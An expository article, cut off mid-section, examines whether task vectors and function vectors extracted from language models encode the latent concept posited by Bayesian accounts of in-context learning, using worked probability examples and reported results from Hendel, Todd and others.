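# Do task vectors identify the latent concept in Bayesian accounts of in-context learning?

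## In-context learning, latent concepts and task vectors

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "happy → sad, tall → short, early → late, hot →" with "cold", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Each completed pair is called a demonstration, and the final word, "hot", is called the query.

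Two lines of research, one theoretical and one experimental, address how this works. The theoretical work treats the demonstrations as evidence about a hidden variable, the latent concept (here, "give the opposite"), which the model infers and uses to answer the query. In the experimental work, researchers run a model on a prompt like the one above, copy a vector from its internal activations, and insert it into a run on "hot →" alone. This vector, called a task vector, makes the model perform the task without any demonstrations. The question is whether the task vector is the model's representation of the inferred concept or only a direction that pushes the model towards the right sort of output.

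Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found that language models often labelled new inputs accurately but failed to state the rule that had generated the labels. A model can therefore predict well without recovering the concept, at least if recovering it means being able to state it.

### The Bayesian account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the most often cited account. It starts from the observation that documents in a model's training text tend to keep to one subject and one form. A short biography on Wikipedia, for instance, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it infers early what kind of document it is processing, and the latent concept is whatever determines that kind. This training doesn't require the model to learn from demonstrations,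 but a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" calls for the same inference, because the step from name to nationality is part of the biography concept. For this prompt, GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

Write D for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for a possible answer and z for a concept. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | D)

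The last factor, p(z | D), is the posterior, the probability of each concept z given the demonstrations D. The factor before it is the prediction assuming z is the right concept. Multiplying the two and summing over all concepts (or integrating, if concepts form a continuum) gives the posterior predictive, an average of the concepts' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. Xie and colleagues condition the posterior on the whole prompt, so the query also counts as evidence. The simpler form above conditions it only on the demonstrations, as papers on task vectors generally do.

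To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only two concepts, "give the opposite" and "give any associated word". The second is much more common in the training text, so the prior odds in favor of opposites are 1 to 9. A pair like "happy → sad" can occur under both concepts, since opposites are also associated words, but suppose it is three times as probable under the first. Each such demonstration then multiplies the odds in favor of opposites by three. Suppose also that the opposites concept gives "cold" a probability of 0.8 for the query "hot", while the association concept gives it 0.2.

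| Demonstrations | Odds for "opposite" | Posterior for "opposite" | Probability of "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

After two demonstrations the two concepts are equally likely, and after four the original odds are reversed. After many more, one concept has nearly all the weight, so the weighted average is close to that concept's prediction. Until then, the answer combines the predictions of both concepts.

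Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of selection also happens when prompts do not look like the training documents. In their setting, a concept is a set of transition probabilities for a hidden Markov model, which steps through unobserved states and emits a token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. The prompts are unusual because they join unrelated demonstrations end to end, and a biography hardly ever runs from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof compares each rival concept with the true one. After n demonstrations, the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true concept's is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. In the example above, r is −ln 3, or about −1.1. If r settles at a negative number, the ratio shrinks exponentially. This happens whenever the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the error that the unnatural joins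 introduce. Longer demonstrations help because they carry more evidence per join. If a rival is too similar to the true concept to rule out, the prediction error still has a bound that tightens as the demonstrations get longer.

The theorem assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly. Under that assumption, it determines the model's predictions but not how the network computes them. A network could match the posterior predictive without storing p(z | D) in any one place, let alone in a single vector.

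To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents (about ten million tokens) drawn from a mixture of five concepts. Small transformers and LSTMs (an older recurrent design) learned in context after training on it, and their accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training documents came from only one concept or consisted of random transitions. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts absent from the training data, as one would expect if the models pick among concepts they already have, or, as a Stanford AI Lab blog post puts it, work by "locating" concepts acquired in pretraining. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%, which fits this account less well, since order makes no difference in the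 two-concept example.

Researchers dispute whether large pretrained models follow the Bayesian account. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, a consistency condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. They reported violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. If they are right, a pretrained model has no exact posterior for a task vector to encode, though the model could still form and encode a rough estimate of the concept.

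### Hidden states and attention heads

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position in the prompt, and its layers update these vectors in turn. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that is often used in this literature, has 28 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A transformer computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position.

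Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. One is the output of a multilayer perceptron, which works on that position alone. The other is the output of the attention heads (GPT-J has 16 per layer), which carry information over from earlier positions. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

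where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m_ℓ the perceptron's output and a_(ℓj) the output of head j. In the antonym prompt the model predicts "cold" from the position of the final arrow, so anything the demonstrations contribute has to arrive there through attention heads. One can look for the task in the running total h_ℓ or in the separate contributions a_(ℓj), and there is an extraction recipe for each.

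### Taking the hidden state at the last separator

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model deals with such a prompt in two steps. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and the later layers apply the rule that θ specifies to the query x. They write this as T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)), where T is the whole model, A is a "learning algorithm" that turns demonstrations into θ, and f is the "rule application". In an ordinary run nothing enforces such a division. The early layers at the final arrow can already draw on the query, and the late layers can go back to the demonstrations. The extraction procedure cuts both links:

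1. Write out the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query and an arrow: "happy → sad, tall → short, early → late, rich →".
2. Run the model and copy the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model again on the real query alone, "hot →", and overwrite the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with the copied vector.

Injection means placing a vector in a run in this way, either by overwriting a hidden state or by adding to it. To choose the layer L, Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a development set, a batch of examples reserved for such choices. They applied the method to 18 tasks with one-token answers, including antonyms, translation, verb forms and capitals of countries, in seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

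Using a dummy query keeps the real query, "hot", out of the vector, but the dummy word, "rich", can still get in. The copied hidden state holds everything the model had computed at that arrow, which may include the dummy word, the prompt's layout and a partial answer to the dummy query as well as the task. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query altogether, which in theory separates the task from the query more cleanly, but that performed poorly.

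### Summing the outputs of selected heads

Todd and colleagues start from the individual heads and average over many prompts. For GPT-J the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect 100 prompts for a task, each with ten correct demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average each head's output over the prompts.
2. Make 25 further prompts per task in which the outputs are shuffled among the inputs, as in "happy → short, tall → late, early → sad, hot →". The pairs no longer show any consistent relation.
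3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Measure how far the probability of the correct answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Average the rises over all shuffled prompts and all tasks (18 of them for GPT-J), rank the heads, and keep the top ten out of 448.
5. For each task, add together the ten heads' average outputs from step 1.

The sum is a function vector. If "cold" has a probability of 0.05 on a shuffled prompt and 0.12 once one head's output has been replaced, that head scores 0.07. Shuffling preserves the vocabulary and layout and destroys only the pairing, so a head should score well by supplying the information the pairing would have provided. The filter is imperfect because a model can sometimes infer the task from wrongly paired words. For larger models, Todd and colleagues kept more heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter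 version of Llama 2. They inject a function vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the layers, without replacing the existing state.

Averaging over 100 prompts removes much of what is specific to a particular query or demonstration and leaves what the prompts for a task have in common. For the antonym task, this includes the mapping from a word to its opposite, but also the format and the kind of word that serves as an answer. The ranking produces one list of heads for all tasks, so the difference between an antonym vector and a translation vector comes entirely from the averages. Todd and colleagues observed that the selected heads attend mainly to the output words of the demonstrations, which is consistent with a mechanism that gathers evidence about the task, but also with one that merely gathers examples of suitable outputs.

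Researchers now use "task vector" for the vectors produced by both methods, and also call the second kind "function vectors." (They also use "task vector" for the difference between two sets of model weights, which is a separate object.) Hendel and colleagues chose their layer, and Todd and colleagues their heads, by the effect on the model's answers. Both methods therefore test whether a vector is useful, but neither includes a separate test of what it represents.

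### Two readings of the same vector

These recipes resemble the Bayesian formula, which has one factor that depends on the demonstrations, p(z | D), and another that applies a concept to the query, p(y | x, z). Hendel and colleagues' scheme has A(S) and f(x; θ) in the same places. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) make the link explicit in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They describe in-context learning as two stages, inferring z and then running an algorithm that depends on z, and they treat the extracted vectors as evidence that models encode z in their intermediate layers and decode it in later ones. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) write the formula with the task vector v in place of the concept z.

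This is the latent-concept reading, in which an extracted task vector encodes either the concept the model has inferred or the posterior over concepts. The two versions differ whenever the evidence is mixed. The formula averages predictions from several concepts, while an injection supplies one vector and yields one prediction. If one concept has nearly all the weight, replacing the average with one vector changes the prediction little. After two demonstrations in the worked example, it would change the prediction considerably, unless the vector could represent even odds between "opposite" and "associated word". The substitution that Kwon and colleagues make also departs from the formula by allowing v to depend on the query as well as the demonstrations, whereas the concept in the formula stays the same whether the query is "hot" or "tall".

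Non-Bayesian learners can also be divided into inferring and applying steps. Hendel and colleagues took their division from statistical learning theory, where a learner fits a parameter to its training examples and then uses the fitted function on new inputs. A linear classifier does this without computing a posterior. A model that picked a single best-fitting rule and kept no record of the alternatives would have the same structure, although the structural similarity to Bayesian inference makes the latent-concept reading natural.

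The steering reading makes a weaker claim, that an extracted task vector is only a steering vector that effectively pushes the model towards task-appropriate outputs. A steering vector is any direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's outputs, whatever it represents. An antonym vector might cause later computations to produce opposites even if the model doesn't rely on it when the demonstrations are in its context, and even if it doesn't track how strongly those demonstrations favour opposites. Injected vectors restore much of the task performance, as we would expect on either reading. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026), which studies traits such as formality and politeness, gives the general reason for caution. A vector can shift outputs in the intended direction without showing which internal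 direction is responsible for the trait. Vectors for the same task can also differ from one another, which adds to the difficulty.

The question remains open partly because of how researchers define task vectors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) points out that researchers usually introduce them through an extraction procedure and validate them mainly by intervening with them, which leaves their precise meaning unclear.

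The steering reading is compatible with the Bayesian account. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models both demonstrations and steering as changing a language model's belief in latent concepts, demonstrations through their likelihoods and steering through the prior. In the two-concept example, a steering vector that multiplies the prior odds by nine has the same effect as two demonstrations. It moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 when there are no demonstrations, and from 1:1 to 9:1 when there are two. The vector is the same in both cases, whereas one that encoded the posterior would have to differ between them.

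## What it would mean for a vector to identify a concept

A task vector could carry information about the concept behind a set of demonstrations in at least four forms:

- the value of the concept, meaning the rule that actually generated the demonstrations
- the most probable concept given the demonstrations, which may be the wrong one
- the whole posterior, with a probability for every concept
- a summary of the demonstrations that is sufficient for prediction, such as a tally of how many fit each concept

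A short prompt is often consistent with several rules, so a model can't reliably represent the true value of the concept from that prompt alone. But researchers choose the task, so they can average over many prompts for it. The resulting function vector can correspond to the true concept even if the model never represents anything so definite in a single run.

The idea of a sufficient summary comes from statistics. A summary s(D) is sufficient for prediction if one can use it in place of the demonstrations and get the same probabilities:

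p(y | x, D) = p(y | x, s(D)) for every query x

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, show that if a perfect next-token predictor's final layers work only from the embedding, the hidden state that represents the text so far, then the predictor must compute a summary of the text that is sufficient for predicting the next token. What the embedding must contain depends on the process that generated the data. For independent draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean, the average and the number of draws are enough. For a hidden Markov model, the posterior over its current state is enough, as is the posterior over hypotheses when one of a discrete list of hypotheses generated the data. But a complete copy of the demonstrations is also sufficient, so a vector can support perfect Bayesian predictions without containing an explicit posterior.

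### Selecting one concept or averaging over several

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of using a posterior. Model averaging uses the weighted average in the Bayesian formula. Model selection predicts with only the most probable concept, z* = argmax p(z | D).

In the earlier example, "cold" had a probability of 0.8 under the concept "opposite" and 0.2 under "associated word". Suppose that "opposite" is the true concept, and that its posterior probability is 0.6 after one prompt and 0.4 after a misleading prompt, with the rest on "associated word" in each case.

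| What the vector encodes | Content at 60/40 | Probability of "cold" | Content at 40/60 | Probability of "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the concept | "opposite" | 0.80 | "opposite" | 0.80 |
| Most probable concept | "opposite" | 0.80 | "associated word" | 0.20 |
| Whole posterior | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Sufficient summary | a tally that implies 60/40 | 0.56 | a tally that implies 40/60 | 0.44 |

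When "opposite" becomes the most probable concept, the probability of "cold" rises only from 0.44 to 0.56 with averaging, but from 0.20 to 0.80 with selection. A vector could also contain more than the model uses, for example if it holds the full posterior but later layers act only on the leading concept. If the vector holds only the leading concept, it has lost the 60/40 split, and later layers could recover that split only by going back to the demonstrations.

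Bigelow and colleagues allow for cases between averaging and selection by raising each posterior probability to a power τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Setting τ to 1 gives averaging, and very large values give selection. With a 60/40 posterior, a τ of 3 gives "opposite" a weight of 0.77, so "cold" has a probability of 0.66. With a τ of 10, the probability is 0.79, almost the same as under selection.

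An observer who sees only the 0.66 can't tell what τ is, because plain averaging over a 77/23 posterior gives the same number. Watching the prediction change over several demonstrations may not help. In the earlier example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and each demonstration triples them. A learner with a τ of 2 behaves exactly like one that averages but starts from odds of 1 to 81 and multiplies them by nine each time. Detecting selection therefore requires an independent estimate of the prior and of how much each demonstration should count.

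Bigelow and colleagues treat sharp switches in a model's outputs as a sign of selection, but averaging can also produce them. For example, if the prior odds of "opposite" were 1 to 1,000 and each demonstration favored it by 100 to 1, its posterior probability would go from 9% after one demonstration to 91% after two.

Averaging over prompts can cause the opposite error, because it can hide sharp switches in the individual runs. If 60 of 100 ambiguous prompts lead the model to select "opposite" and 40 lead it to select "associated word", the mean of the 100 vectors lies 60% of the way from the "associated word" vector to the "opposite" vector. A single vector for a 60/40 posterior would lie in the same place if the model encoded probabilities linearly, so only vectors from individual prompts can distinguish the two cases.

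### Relabelling the concepts

Bayesian accounts define a concept in different ways. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) list several definitions, including the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model, a topic in a topic model, and a representation of the task inside the language model. They would count as a concept any latent information that helps in-context learning.

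Even if everyone agreed on a list of concepts, the model's predictions wouldn't determine how it represents them. Let g be a one-to-one relabelling and write w = g(z). Then

Σ_w p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | D)

because every term on the left has exactly one equal term on the right. We can number "opposite" 1 and "associated word" 2, or the other way round, as long as the step that applies the concept uses the same numbering.

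Vectors allow many more relabellings than a numbered list. A network's outputs would stay the same if it multiplied all its task vectors by an invertible matrix and its later layers undid the multiplication. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a small example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that should be 1 only if both inputs are. The middle layer stores the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes about (0.94, −0.34) and (0, 1) becomes about (0.34, 0.94). Each stored number mixes the two inputs, so a researcher who looked for the first input in the first stored number would not find it on its own. The pair still preserves both inputs, and the output step rotates them back before adding them.

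Ordinary training doesn't favor one labelling of the latent variable over another. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) explain in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that the usual training objective for in-context learners scores only output probabilities. The latent variable is implicit in this objective, and the model's predictions already sum over it. They add that even if we knew what the variable was, the best way to represent it would remain unclear. A designer can impose a representation by building an explicit bottleneck for the variable into a small model, but pretrained language models have no such component.

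A system can also make Bayesian predictions without a separate variable for the concept. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes (the computational level) from the algorithm and physical mechanism it uses. The Bayesian formula is a claim about the computational level. For example, if every possible bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the posterior predictive probability of another head after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A program can get this exact Bayesian answer by keeping two counters and evaluating the fraction, without representing the bias or computing a posterior over it.

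Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in four tosses. Its true bias is 0.5, the most probable bias is 0.75, and the correct prediction for the next toss is 4/6, or about 0.67. The counters encode the posterior in the sense that they determine it when combined with the prior. The prediction does not determine the posterior, even with the prior. A coin that has landed heads on its only toss also gets 0.67, but one more head should raise the probability to 0.75 for that coin and to only 0.71 for the coin with four tosses. A hidden state containing only the 0.67 would still be enough for the next answer. A transformer could work this way because it can go back to the earlier tokens when the next toss arrives.

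These examples limit what "identify" can reasonably require. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. For a task vector, we can ask only for uniqueness up to relabelling. The researcher has to declare in advance which differences between encodings don't matter, such as those produced by an invertible linear transformation. The evidence then identifies the encoding if all the candidates that fit it differ only in those ways. Differences in components that have no effect on the outputs, which Venkatesh and Kurapath use in their proof about steering vectors, also have to be declared irrelevant in advance.

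Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations of a network can fail to be unique in more serious ways. They trained networks on logic functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Several different algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and a single algorithm matched it at several locations. Two algorithms that compute different intermediate quantities are not relabellings of each other. Méloux and colleagues question whether uniqueness is necessary, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. By that standard, a good steering vector needs no further justification, but saying that it identifies the latent concept is a stronger claim than saying that it is useful.

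### Swapping the vector between prompts

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than success after injection. It starts with a proposed algorithm. Here, the demonstrations determine z, and z and the query together determine the answer. According to Geiger and colleagues, the network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network have matching effects.

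The main tool is the interchange intervention, which takes an internal state from a run on one input and puts it into a run on another. For a task vector, it could work as follows:

1. Run the model on an antonym prompt that ends with a dummy query, "happy → sad, tall → short, rich →", and copy the vector that supposedly encodes z.
2. Take a second prompt with translations into Spanish, "dog → perro, house → casa, hot →". The normal answer is "caliente".
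3. In the proposed algorithm, replace the second prompt's concept with "opposite" and keep the query. The answer becomes "cold".
4. Make the same replacement in the network and compare its answer.

If the network answers "caliente", it is still getting the task from something other than the vector. If it answers "poor", the vector carried the answer to the dummy query instead of the rule. Hendel and colleagues inject their vector in a similar way, but into a prompt with no demonstrations, so the vector doesn't have to override another concept.

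Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's result matches the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network at 100%, and as an approximate one below that. A test of the posterior version of the latent-concept reading must compare probabilities as well as top answers. If a vector from a 60/40 prompt replaces one in a 90/10 run, the probability of "cold" should fall from 0.74 to 0.56, even though "cold" may remain the top answer. Geiger and colleagues' framework allows this comparison because researchers can choose how to measure the similarity between the network's result and the algorithm's. Even a perfect score would not distinguish the posterior from a tally that determines it, but this doesn't matter if we have already agreed to ignore relabellings.

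A vector can steer a model well and still fail an interchange intervention, which replaces its value on one prompt with its value on another. Suppose a direction in the hidden state has the value 0 for every prompt, but setting it to 5 makes the model produce opposites. Swapping its value between prompts replaces 0 with 0 and changes nothing, so the model can't be using this direction to represent the task. Geiger and colleagues conclude that success with interchange interventions implies an ability to control the model, but not the reverse. Task vectors come from real runs, which makes this extreme case less likely, but adding a function vector to an existing hidden state can still create a combination that no ordinary prompt would produce.

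Interchange interventions can succeed even when a network doesn't use the proposed algorithm. The concept may occupy only part of a hidden state, so researchers often search for a map that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models, using a task in which the model has to name the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". These models had learned nothing, so the match can't show that they worked out the recipient in the proposed way.

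The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes the network encodes concepts linearly. Copying an entire hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did, requires no map, but it transfers everything else in that state too.

### Predictions of the two readings

The table applies these distinctions to six tests and to simple injection. It gives both the posterior and selection versions of the latent-concept reading where they differ. The last column lists outcomes that fit both readings and so don't distinguish between them.

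| Test | Latent-concept reading | Steering reading | Shared outcome, decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection without demonstrations | The model performs the task | The model performs the task | Higher accuracy |
| Graded uncertainty | Posterior version: predictions match the posterior, e.g. 0.56 at 60/40. Selection version: the vector changes only when another concept takes the lead | The vector can have any strength, whatever the posterior | A stronger effect after more demonstrations |
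| Change of prompt format | Vectors for one concept agree across formats, up to relabelling, and are interchangeable | Vectors may depend on the format | Some transfer between formats |
| Change of query | One vector works for every query that the demonstrations would let the model answer | The vector may work for only some of these queries | Success on typical queries |
| Wrong labels | Posterior version: the vector shifts towards rival concepts as far as the posterior does. Selection version: it stays the same until a rival takes the lead | The vector may weaken by any amount or not at all | Lower accuracy with more wrong labels |
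| Mixture of tasks | Posterior version: each task's answers appear in proportion to its posterior. Selection version: one task wins | Any blend, including answers that belong to neither task | Answers from one of the tasks |
| Removal from an ordinary run | Predictions return to what they would be without demonstrations | Performance may survive | Lower accuracy |

Most of these tests can refute a version of the latent-concept reading but not the steering reading, which rules out very little. A close match with a precise prediction would still be evidence for the latent-concept reading. For example, if vectors from many prompts reproduced the correct posterior probabilities, the steering reading would imply a remarkable coincidence, since the pushes would all need to have exactly the right strengths.

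The prediction about formats depends on how broadly we define a concept. If a concept is only the relation between a word and its opposite, "happy → sad" and "Q: happy A: sad" express the same concept, and their vectors should be interchangeable. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a concept governs the transitions between all tokens, including the separators, so a vector that changes with the format could then encode a broader concept. Researchers have to fix the definition before they compare the vectors, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by changing it.

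The query raises a similar difficulty because it may itself be evidence about the concept. Zhu and colleagues assume that inputs are independent of the latent variable, so the query can't change the posterior. In Xie and colleagues' account, the concept also generates the inputs, so a query such as "Paris", which has no opposite, would lower the probability of the antonym concept. A vector that shifts a little with the query is therefore compatible with the latent-concept reading, but a vector that failed to produce antonyms for ordinary adjectives would count against it.

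The correct concept can remain in the posterior after a wrong label. How much the posterior should shift depends on the label error rate under each concept, so a vector that barely changes after one wrong label is not yet evidence for steering.

Suppose a prompt mixes two concepts, with half the demonstrations giving opposites and half giving Spanish translations. If both concepts allow for some errors and are otherwise equally plausible, each has a posterior of about 50%. Under the posterior version, the model gives "cold" and "caliente" roughly equal probability for the query "hot". Pushing the model towards opposites and Spanish at the same time could instead produce "frío", the Spanish word for "cold", which neither concept gives. One could add a third concept, "give the opposite in Spanish", but none of the demonstrations fits it.

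The removal test needs a suitable replacement for the vector. In the earlier example with four demonstrations, removing their influence should return the probability of "cold" from 0.74 to 0.26, its value without demonstrations. The natural replacement is therefore a vector from a prompt without demonstrations, since zeros or random noise might also disrupt unrelated computations. If performance doesn't fall, either the model doesn't depend on this vector or it has another copy of the information. If performance falls, the model probably uses something in the vector, but as Geiger and colleagues point out, ablation can't show how.

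## Injection and ablation experiments

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. published the first experiments on task vectors in 2023. Both groups found that an injected vector can replace much of what the demonstrations contribute, and concluded that the vector represents the task. Later researchers reproduced the effect, but they also created more effective vectors without using any demonstrations, which weakens the case for that conclusion.

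### Replacing the demonstrations with a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues ran each of their seven models on 18 tasks in three ways: with demonstrations, with the query alone, and with the query alone plus an injected task vector. Averaged over the tasks, the injected vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. With the query alone, they reached only 10–20%. Individual tasks varied much more than these averages suggest:

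| Model and task | Query alone | Injected vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B, verb to "-ing" form | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| LLaMA 13B, last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Pythia 12B, next letter of the alphabet | 15% | 96% | 76% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |

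The Spanish vector recovered only about a quarter of the improvement that demonstrations gave, but the next-letter vector did better than the demonstrations. Injection therefore doesn't simply reproduce what happens in an ordinary run.

To test whether the later layers also use the demonstrations directly, Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another. With demonstrations of the past tense ("go → went") and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Its output also followed a capitalisation vector over next-letter demonstrations 77% of the time, and a "first item" vector over "last item" demonstrations 78% of the time. They concluded that the model relies mainly on the vector rather than the demonstrations.

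This is closer to an interchange intervention than injection into a prompt with only a query is. The "-ing" result is the most convincing of the three because no model produced that form from the query alone. The list result is weaker. The LLaMA models gave the first item 77–96% of the time without demonstrations, so erasing the information about "last" might have been enough to restore this default. The copied states may also have carried information about what kind of word should come next.

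Hendel and colleagues then made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query, and plotted them in two dimensions. Each task formed its own cluster, so the vectors don't mainly encode the dummy query or the particular demonstrations. But most of the tasks also require different kinds of answers, such as capital letters, French words or cities, and vectors that encoded only the kind of answer would form clusters too. The separate clusters for "next letter" and "previous letter" are harder to explain this way, because both tasks have single letters as answers.

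They also used the model's output step to decode the vectors into next-token probabilities. In LLaMA 13B, the 20 most probable tokens for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", and those for the previous-letter vector included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words had appeared in the prompts. But most of the other tokens were unrelated, and results differed between models. The "-ing" vector in GPT-J gave possible answers ("getting", "storing", "working"), while the translation vector in Pythia 12B gave mostly fragments and common words such as "in" and "and".

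### Function vectors in unfamiliar prompts

Todd and colleagues added their function vectors to prompts with shuffled demonstrations and to prompts with only a query. The table gives average accuracies for six tasks. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten unshuffled demonstrations, so the accuracies are relative to the model's ordinary ten-shot performance.

| Model | Shuffled | Shuffled + vector | Query alone | Query + vector |
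|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Selecting the heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added GPT-J's average hidden state for the task, accuracy on the query alone was only 9.5%. Function vectors were much more effective in shuffled prompts than with the query alone. Shuffled prompts still show the model the format and the kind of answer, so a function vector apparently supplies the missing relation between inputs and outputs better than it supplies the format or the kind of answer. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with only the query and the function vector was 46% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 2.

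The vectors also worked in prompts very different from the originals. Across 20 other templates without demonstrations, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6% to 40%, though results varied widely between templates. The antonym vector had effects of a similar size in ordinary sentences. For example, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it. In these tests, Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token.

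With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". It sometimes continued the passage in French, although the demonstrations had contained only single words. Todd and colleagues inferred that the vector had captured more than the demonstrated task. The vector could encode a broad concept such as "translate into French", but it would have the same effect if it only made French words more likely in general.

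Todd and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the steering reading, in which the vector merely favours certain output words. Decoding the vectors through the output step often gave such words; the singular-to-plural vector, for example, gave plural nouns. They then built new vectors that gave the same 100 top words with the same relative probabilities. For antonyms, the original vector reached 48.2% accuracy and the new one 4.8%. Matching the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens raised this to 39.6%, but that also constrains the vector much more tightly. For capitals, the original reached 83.2%, the 100-word version 58.1% and the full version 29.0%. A function vector therefore contains more than a list of likely answers, although the additional information need not be a concept.

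### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If vectors encode tasks in separable parts, it should be possible to assemble a new task from old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To get a vector for "capital of the last country", they calculated

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The subtraction is meant to remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital", so the model should answer "Paris". They compared this combined vector with ten demonstrations of the new task and with a function vector extracted from such demonstrations. In GPT-J, the results were mixed:

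| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the first letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The result for capitals is hard to reconcile with the posterior version of the latent-concept reading. A vector that encoded only what the model had inferred from ten demonstrations shouldn't produce nearly twice as many correct answers as the demonstrations do. The combined vector may instead specify a definite task that the model had trouble inferring. The failures on translation and antonyms show that this arithmetic doesn't work for function vectors in general. The Bayesian formula doesn't predict that the arithmetic would work at all.

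### What happens after injection

In the original experiments, the rest of the network had to turn the vector into an answer. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) examined this step with patterns of arbitrary words. In the ABA task, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp". In the ABB task, it repeats the second. The two tasks have the same format and vocabulary, so a difference between their vectors can't come from the kind of answer, as it can when one task's answers are capital cities and the other's are French words.

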